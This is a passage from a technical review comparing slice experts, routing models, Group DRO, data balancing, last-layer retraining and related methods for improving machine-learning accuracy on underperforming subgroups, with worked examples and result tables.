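Yao and colleagues added PRIME to 13 kinds of click model and trained each five times on Avazu and on Criteo, another public advertising dataset. Average AUC rose for 11 of the 13 on each dataset. The median gain was 0.0022 on Avazu and 0.0066 on Criteo. Yao and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that a gain of about 0.001 matters in large commercial systems. The median is a better guide than the mean, which reached 0.0252 on Criteo mainly because two of the models repeatedly failed to train properly without PRIME.

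The PRIME experiments also included a control that the tests of slice-based learning lack. On four models, they compared PRIME with a component of about the same size that treats every input alike. This component raised AUC on Avazu by 0.0019, and PRIME raised it by 0.0012 more. Extra capacity therefore accounts for about 60% of PRIME's gain.

Two more tests suggest that the routing itself is useful. Giving all experts equal weight lowered AUC by 0.0018, and shuffling the router's weights among the examples lowered it by 0.0017. Shuffling keeps each expert's total weight the same but breaks the link between inputs and experts, much as random slices do. In Penha and Hauff's ranking experiment, random slices did about as well overall as designed ones, so PRIME gives clearer evidence that it matters which inputs an expert handles.

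PRIME also reduced the gap in gradient similarity between real and random groups by 34%, from 0.302 to 0.198. But the addition without routing achieved about three quarters of that reduction, lowering the gap to 0.225. Yao and colleagues don't report AUC for any subgroup, so it is unclear whether the gains came from the groups with competing gradients.

Routing can also fail if the router is given the wrong features, and slice indicators have a similar limit. On Criteo, PRIME lowered the AUC of the GDCN model from 0.8066 to 0.8041. GDCN combines its input features over several layers, and the router was using the features from before they were combined. Moving the router to a later layer raised the AUC to 0.8063, still slightly below the original.

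PRIME adds about 120,000 parameters to models with 16 to 19 million. Predictions took 8% longer on one model and 29% longer on another, because every expert runs on every input. Several of the researchers work at Ant Group or Alibaba, but they report no online test, so PRIME's effect on a live advertising system is unknown.

### Live tests

An online A/B test gives randomly chosen users a new version of a product and compares them with users of the old one. It can show whether people benefit, which neither AUC nor agreement with an old router can. But companies often test many changes at once. *Closing the Auto-Research Loop* (2026), which describes a search-ranking system, reports that its live tests bundle changes, so they don't measure the effect of each change separately.

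*Heterogeneous Ranking in Industrial-Scale Recommender Systems* (Bai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a more specific live test of a new ranking model for Google Discover, a personalised feed of web articles, videos and posts. The model has four experts and uses the content type and similar labels to weight the experts and adjust their outputs. As in slice-based learning, people define the groups, but the model doesn't reserve an expert for each one.

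In seven-day tests on 1% of traffic, the number of daily users rose by 0.22% (±0.11 points at 95% confidence), and the rate at which people engaged with varied content rose by 0.54% (±0.07 points). These gains are small but unlikely to be due to chance. The new model was less than 5% larger than the old one.

The live test compared the complete new model with the old one, so it can't separate the effect of the content labels from that of adding experts. Bai and colleagues tested the two separately only offline, using a score that combines overall AUC with AUC between content types. For positive reactions such as clicks and likes, the score was 0.679 for the old model, 0.686 with ordinary experts and 0.691 when content labels were added. For negative reactions such as dismissals, ordinary experts lowered the score from 0.939 to 0.934, while the full model raised it to 0.949.

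The offline results also show a trade-off between content types. For negative reactions, the AUC for distinguishing videos that users dismissed from articles they did not dismiss rose from 0.830 to 0.900, but the AUC for distinguishing dismissed articles from videos they did not dismiss fell from 0.971 to 0.960. The live results cover the feed as a whole, with no separate figures for videos or articles.

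## Comparisons with reweighting, balancing and retraining

An engineer who can name a weak slice can use group-robust training, which aims to raise worst-group accuracy without changing the model's architecture. Its best-known forms are group distributionally robust optimisation, which changes the loss; data balancing, which changes how the training data is sampled; and last-layer retraining. All three are simpler to build than slice experts, so slice experts are only worth adding if they do better.

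### Group distributionally robust optimisation

In average-loss training, a group's influence depends on its size. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) ignores size and minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest:

min over θ of max over g of L_g(θ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters and L_g is the mean loss on group g. Training on only the worst group at each step can be unstable. The usual algorithm, which Delzer and Bender (2026) describe in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, updates the model on all groups at once and gives more weight to groups with high past losses. One update has three steps:

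1. Multiply each group's weight q_g by exp(ηL_g), where η is a small step size.
2. Divide the results by their total, so that the weights again add up to 1.
3. Change the parameters to reduce the weighted loss Σ q_g L_g.

Suppose group A holds 98% of the training data and group B holds 2%. Their losses are 0.2 and 1.2, both weights start at 0.5, and η is 0.1. The first step raises the weights to 0.510 for A and 0.564 for B, and the second normalizes them to 0.475 and 0.525. For the third step, suppose the model has one parameter, and the loss gradients are 1 for A and −1 for B. The weighted gradient is 0.475 − 0.525 = −0.05, so the parameter rises and B improves. With average-loss training, the gradient would be 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96, so the parameter would fall and B would get worse.

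If neither loss changed for 30 updates, B's weight would reach 0.95. In practice, A's loss rises as B's falls. When gradients conflict like this, training settles where the two losses are equal.

This method can fail if a flexible model memorises the few examples in a small group. The group's training loss then falls to almost zero and the group loses its extra weight, while accuracy on new examples stays low. Group DRO therefore needs strong regularisation or early stopping. Engineers can also add C/√n_g to the loss of a group with n_g examples, where C is a constant they choose. If C is 1, this adds 0.13 to the loss of a group of 56 examples and 0.02 to that of a group of 3,498. The added amount does not depend on the model's parameters, so it affects training only through the group weights.

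### Balancing the data

*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi et al., 2021) tested two simpler methods. Subsampling discards examples at random until every group is as small as the smallest. Reweighting keeps all the examples but draws more often from small groups, so that each group appears equally often in training. Engineers can instead balance the classes, which requires no group labels.

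Subsampling every group to the size of the smallest can discard nearly all the data. Waterbirds has 4,795 training images in four groups, the smallest with 56, so the balanced set has 224. The balanced set for CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, has 5,548 of the 162,770 training images.

*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) explains how discarding data can help, using linear classifiers and training data that a straight boundary can separate perfectly. With enough training, the boundary ends up halfway between the closest points of the two classes, so its position depends only on extreme examples. The extremes of a larger sample usually lie further from its centre, so the larger class pushes the boundary towards the smaller one.

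Suppose each class follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the two centres are at −3.5 and 3.5. The most extreme point on one side typically lies about 3.85 from the centre in a sample of 10,000, and about 2.51 in a sample of 100. The boundary therefore shifts by (3.85 − 2.51)/2 = 0.67 towards the smaller class, which raises that class's error rate from 0.02% to 0.23%. Cutting the larger class to 100 examples would, on average, put the boundary back in the middle. If the values had a hard limit that both samples nearly reached, discarding data would make no difference.

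The benefit of reweighting can disappear with long training. In a simulated task, Idrissi and colleagues found that a reweighted model did well at first but got worse on the weakest group as training continued. This may be because, for a linear classifier on separable data, positive weights don't change where the boundary finally settles.

### Retraining the last layer

Last-layer retraining, also known as Deep Feature Reweighting, starts with a model trained in the ordinary way. The engineer freezes every layer except the last, then retrains that layer on a set with equal numbers of examples from every group, preferably examples held out from the original training. The method assumes that the frozen layers have already learned useful features and that the last layer relies too heavily on misleading ones. It changes far fewer parameters than a single full-size slice expert adds.

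The retrained layer still applies one linear rule to every input. Suppose a simplified language requires questions to begin with the verb and statements with the subject. Let u be 1 if the verb comes first and −1 otherwise, and let s be 1 for questions and −1 for statements. A sentence is grammatical when u × s = 1. No weighted sum of u and s can classify all four combinations correctly, so if these are the only features, the layer misclassifies every sentence in at least one combination, however well the engineer balances the data.

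Separate experts for questions and statements could each learn the right rule from u alone. Group DRO might also succeed, because it can train the backbone to produce u × s as a feature. So a slice with its own decision rule doesn't always need an expert, but retraining only the last layer isn't enough.

### Balancing compared with specialised methods

Idrissi and colleagues compared these methods on four datasets: CelebA, Waterbirds, MultiNLI and CivilComments. In MultiNLI, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and words such as "never" often accompany contradictions. In CivilComments, a model recognises toxic comments, and the groups depend on whether a comment mentions an identity such as a religion. For every method and dataset, the team tried 50 random combinations of settings and ran each five times.

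The table shows worst-group accuracy. Just Train Twice needs no group labels for training because it repeats the examples that an earlier model got wrong.

| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average-loss training | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| Just Train Twice | 75.6 | 85.6 | 67.5 | 67.8 | 74.1 |
| Reweighted classes | 82.9 | 86.1 | 68.0 | 67.5 | 76.2 |
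| Subsampled classes | 79.9 | 82.4 | 64.9 | 51.2 | 69.6 |
| Reweighted groups | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
| Subsampled groups | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

Group DRO has the highest average only because of MultiNLI. On the other three datasets, it averages 81.3, while subsampling groups averages 82.2. Subsampling groups was also faster, taking 5 minutes per pass through the data instead of 39. But discarding data can hurt performance, as subsampling classes lowered worst-group accuracy on CivilComments by 10 points.

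Group labels mattered more for choosing a model than for training one. The scores in the table come from models chosen by their worst-group accuracy on validation data. When Idrissi and colleagues chose models by average accuracy instead, Group DRO's average score fell from 80.5 to 65.6. Ordinary training scored 73.5 when group labels were used only to choose the model, about 8 points more than Group DRO scored when they were used only for training.

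### Four kinds of shift

The largest of these comparisons is *Change is Hard*, in which Yang and colleagues tested 20 algorithms on 12 datasets of images, text and medical data, training over 10,000 models. They divide the problem by writing a model's probability for an answer y as a product of three factors:

P(y | x) = [evidence from core features] × [P(a | y, core) / P(a | core)] × P(y)

Core features are the ones that determine the answer, and *a* stands for other attributes, such as the background of a photograph. The middle factor describes how strongly an attribute is associated with an answer. In CelebA's training data, 5.7% of blond people are men, compared with 41.9% of all people. If we ignore core features, the factor is 0.057/0.419, or about 0.14, so a model that has learned these frequencies is much less likely to classify a man as blond.

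Yang and colleagues distinguish four basic shifts between training and test data:

- **Spurious correlation:** an attribute goes with an answer in training but not in the test.
- **Attribute imbalance:** some values of an attribute are much rarer in training.
- **Class imbalance:** some answers are much rarer in training.
- **Attribute generalisation:** the test contains values of an attribute that never occur in training.

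They found that existing algorithms improved results for some of these shifts but not for others. Balancing cannot fix the last shift, where a group has no training examples, because there is nothing to reweight. A slice expert for that group would have nothing to train on either.

Yang and colleagues also tested choosing the model with the highest worst-class accuracy, which requires no group labels in validation, and found it surprisingly effective. This method suits cases where the weak group is part of a weak class, but it can miss a small failing group inside a class with high overall accuracy.

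### The cost of a better worst group

Yang and colleagues also found a fundamental trade-off between worst-group accuracy and other metrics, such as the lowest precision on any class. CelebA's training counts can illustrate how this arises. Suppose one model recognises blond hair in 90% of blond women but only 40% of blond men, and labels 3% of non-blond women and 0.5% of non-blond men as blond. Suppose a second model is 90% accurate in every group.

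| Model | Worst-group accuracy | Overall accuracy | Precision for "blond" |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | 96.6% | 89% |
| Second | 90% | 90.0% | 61% |

Most people in the dataset aren't blond, so even a modest error rate among them produces thousands of false positives. Whether the second model is better depends on how much those false positives matter.

Results on real datasets vary. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) presents MARLA, a method that needs no group labels. On the chest X-ray dataset CheXpert, MARLA raised worst-group accuracy from 41.7% to 75.3% but lowered average accuracy from 88.6% to 79.6%. On CelebA, it raised worst-group accuracy from 57.6% to 82.8%, while average accuracy stayed at about 95%.

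### Two validation images per group

Unlike Idrissi and colleagues, who had enough data to choose between models reliably, Delzer and Bender tested what happens with very little. Eight of their nine datasets had 1,000 images for training and validation, and the smallest groups each had 8 training images and 2 validation images. Delzer and Bender first trained models in the ordinary way, then tried to correct them.

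Worst-group accuracy, averaged over the nine datasets, rose from 22% to 36% with last-layer retraining and to 48% with Group DRO. The highest average, 63%, came from a method that generates altered images and labels them with a teacher model. In these tests the teacher was trained on balanced data, which gave this method information that was not available to the others.

With two validation images, a group's measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A model that is right half the time on that group has a 25% chance of getting both images right, and a model with a true accuracy of 90% has a 19% chance of missing at least one.

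The choice became erratic. For example, on a version of CelebA where the model had to recognise smiling, Group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 4.8% with correct group labels and 40.8% with labels inferred by clustering, even though 80% of the images that clustering assigned to one of the rare groups did not belong there. Delzer and Bender attribute such reversals mainly to the tiny validation groups.

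Last-layer retraining was also limited because the team retrained on images that the model had already seen. In most cases the model already classified all 32 of them correctly, so the loss was close to zero and the layer barely changed. On the ninth dataset, microscope images of ovarian follicles, there were 93 images per group and worst-group accuracy rose from 48.1% to 70.8%. Using new images, as the method's inventors recommend, would probably have helped on the smaller datasets too.

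### When some groups are missing

Gourabathina and colleagues study what happens when engineers know only some of the groups that matter. They prove that any set of two or more groups contains at least one for which one of two things is true when it is left out of Group DRO. Either average-loss training already gives an optimal solution for the remaining groups, or Group DRO has an optimal solution that is worse for the omitted group than average-loss training.

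Suppose there are three groups of equal size and two candidate models. The first model has losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 on the three groups, and the second has losses of 0.4, 0.4 and 1.5. If the engineer lists only the first two groups, Group DRO favors the second model because its highest listed loss is 0.4 instead of 0.5. Average-loss training favors the first model, whose loss on the unlisted group is one-fifth as high. Slice-based learning is less likely to neglect an unlisted group because its base loss covers every example, including those that no slicing function selects.

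MARLA tries to avoid the need for a list:

1. Train an ordinary model on 80% of the training data.
2. On the other 20%, weight each example by exp(γ(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. With γ = 4, an example with p = 0.1 counts about 25 times as much as one with p = 0.9.
3. Find the few directions in feature space along which the weighted examples vary most.
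4. Learn a correction to the model's logits that uses only those directions.

With ten directions and two classes, the correction has only 20 parameters. Gourabathina and colleagues tested it with one attribute known during validation and measured worst-group accuracy over a wider set of groups. On CivilComments, for example, the known attribute was whether a comment mentions one particular identity. The table shows five of the nine settings.

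| Dataset, known attribute | Average-loss training | Group DRO | Last-layer retraining | MARLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert, race | 41.7 | 69.6 | 63.9 | 73.4 |
| CheXpert, gender | 41.7 | 70.0 | 63.4 | 73.3 |
| CivilComments, Black | 48.0 | 66.7 | 66.5 | 66.1 |
| CivilComments, LGBTQ | 48.0 | 62.9 | 64.0 | 66.8 |
| CivilComments, Muslim | 48.0 | 63.3 | 64.1 | 65.2 |

MARLA had the highest score in six of the nine settings, though other methods beat it on CheXpert. Its lead over Group DRO and last-layer retraining is uncertain, because each score averages only three runs and Group DRO's results on CheXpert had a standard deviation of more than 7 points. All three methods much more clearly outperformed average-loss training. Using an incomplete list of groups can do harm in theory, but in these tests it worked far better than using no list.

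Restricting the correction to certain directions also helped. When Gourabathina and colleagues retrained the whole last layer without that restriction, worst-group accuracy fell from 90.1% to 82.0% on Waterbirds and from 75.3% to 56.4% on CheXpert. This is evidence against the idea that a weak group mainly needs more capacity.

### Changing the loss or the parameters

*Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) comes closest to separating the effect of the loss from that of the parameters. A tabular foundation model is a pretrained network that makes predictions for a new table by comparing each row with labelled examples. Kim and colleagues clustered the model's features within each class to estimate groups, then applied Group DRO to those groups. In their preferred version, they trained only a small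 network that adjusts the model's attention to each labelled example.

They also trained other parts of the same model, TabPFN-3, with both losses. The table gives worst-group accuracy averaged over five datasets. The model scored 47.94 without any adaptation.

| Part trained | Share of parameters | Average loss | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention adjustment | 0.016% | 47.34 | 72.57 |
| Input adapter | 0.063–0.155% | 45.45 | 66.64 |
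| Decoder | 0.804% | 48.68 | 71.93 |
| Everything except the decoder | 99.196% | 48.39 | 68.92 |
| Whole model | about 100% | 48.00 | 68.98 |

Switching to Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 21 to 25 points in every row. The choice of parameters changed it by at most 6 points with Group DRO and about 3 with average loss. On these datasets, then, the model already had the capacity it needed, but average-loss training did not use it.

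On census data about income in Massachusetts, where the original model was already fairly accurate on the weakest group, the same method lowered worst-group accuracy from 77.02% to 70.93%. Worst-group accuracy rose by 10.5 points from 59.87% in Arizona and by 8.4 points from 63.50% in Michigan. Kim and colleagues report averages that count every group equally, so their results don't show how overall accuracy changed.

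### Training mixes that aren't balanced

Exact balance may be unnecessary as well as expensive. In *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) study how the mix of groups in the training data affects accuracy on a balanced test set. They model the features as bell curves and describe each mix by three numbers: the share of positive examples, how often the misleading attribute agrees with the label among positive examples, and how often it does among negative examples.

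In one theoretical case, a perfectly balanced mix of groups gives an accuracy of 92.1%, while the best tenth of all mixes reach at least 91.8%. Some unbalanced mixes do as well as the balanced one because the background carries no information about the species. For example, if 80% of waterbirds and 80% of landbirds appear over water, and there are equal numbers of each kind of bird, the best classifier in this theory ignores the background and also reaches 92.1%. However, the theory considers only proportions, and a real training set still needs enough examples of every group.

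Pan and colleagues then trained models on 343 mixes for each of four image and text datasets and again found many unbalanced mixes that performed about as well as the balanced one. They also derived the direction in which a small change to the mix should raise average group accuracy fastest. Following this direction improved results faster than moving straight towards balance, but they tested this only from starting points where the theory predicted a clear advantage.

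In one of these cases, they repeated examples until the mix matched a target. Using their own target instead of exact balance raised worst-group accuracy from 36.6% to 54.1%. A similar comparison for discarding examples is unreliable, because the table lists ordinary subsampling with a worst-group accuracy of 83.7%, which cannot be higher than the average group accuracy, listed as 77.7%.

### Requirements of each method

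| | Group DRO | Balancing groups | Last-layer retraining | Slice-based learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group information for training | A label for every example | A label for every example | Labels for a smaller set | Slicing functions, which may be inaccurate |
| Overlapping slices | Possible, with a separate loss for each | Hard to balance together | Hard to balance together | Built in |
| Parameters added | None | None | None | An indicator and an expert per slice |
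| Parameters trained | All | All | Last layer | All |
| Most suitable cause | Misleading cues | Misleading cues | Misleading cues, if the features are good | A different decision rule |

All four methods need validation data with enough examples of each group or slice to choose a model and to check that performance improved on the weak ones.

Slice-based learning has an advantage over balancing when slices overlap. The 11 slicing functions for CoLA could divide sentences into as many as 2¹¹ = 2,048 combinations. The 7,200 training sentences would average 3.5 per combination, which is far too few to balance, and many combinations would be empty.

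Slice experts handle misleading cues poorly, because a slicing function usually can't use the correct answer. In CelebA the failing group is blond men, but a function given only the photograph can at best select men. Of the 68,261 men in the training data, only 1,387 are blond, so an expert trained on this slice could be 98% accurate by always answering "not blond". It would learn the same shortcut as the original model, perhaps more strongly. Group DRO and balancing avoid this by treating blond men as a separate group during training.

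Small groups and bad labels are a problem for all of these methods. Subsampling leaves less data, and giving a small group more weight makes a model more likely to memorise it. Random label errors in one group can also keep Group DRO from improving the others. If 20% of a group's labels are wrong at random, the lowest achievable loss on that group is about 0.50. Because Group DRO minimises the loss on the worst group, reducing any other group's loss below 0.50 does not improve its objective, even if a better model could reach 0.10 there.

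### Testing slice experts against these methods

Idrissi and colleagues, Delzer and Bender, and Gourabathina and colleagues did not include slice-based learning in their comparisons, and it isn't among the algorithms that Yang and colleagues name. The closest evidence comes from the 2019 benchmarks, where slice experts did at least as well as larger loss weights, and from Amazon's test, where they did better than upsampling. Neither included Group DRO or last-layer retraining.

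A direct comparison would use the same backbone, slice information and amount of tuning for every method. Researchers could follow the design of Idrissi and colleagues and train each method with 50 random combinations of settings, five times each. Comparing average-loss training, group subsampling, Group DRO, last-layer retraining and slice-based learning this way would take 1,250 training runs per dataset. The researchers would choose every model by the same rule on validation data, score it once on separate test data, and report overall accuracy and precision as well as results on the worst slice.

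Each validation slice would need about 1,000 examples to bring the margin of error on an accuracy of 80% down to about 2.5 points.

The datasets should also differ in why the model does poorly on the slice. One could contain a slice with its own decision rule, such as the question example above, and another could contain a misleading cue, such as sex in CelebA. If slice experts work as intended, they should beat last-layer retraining on the first dataset and lose to group balancing on the second. If Group DRO also matched them on the first dataset, changing the loss would be enough even for the kind of slice that suits experts best.
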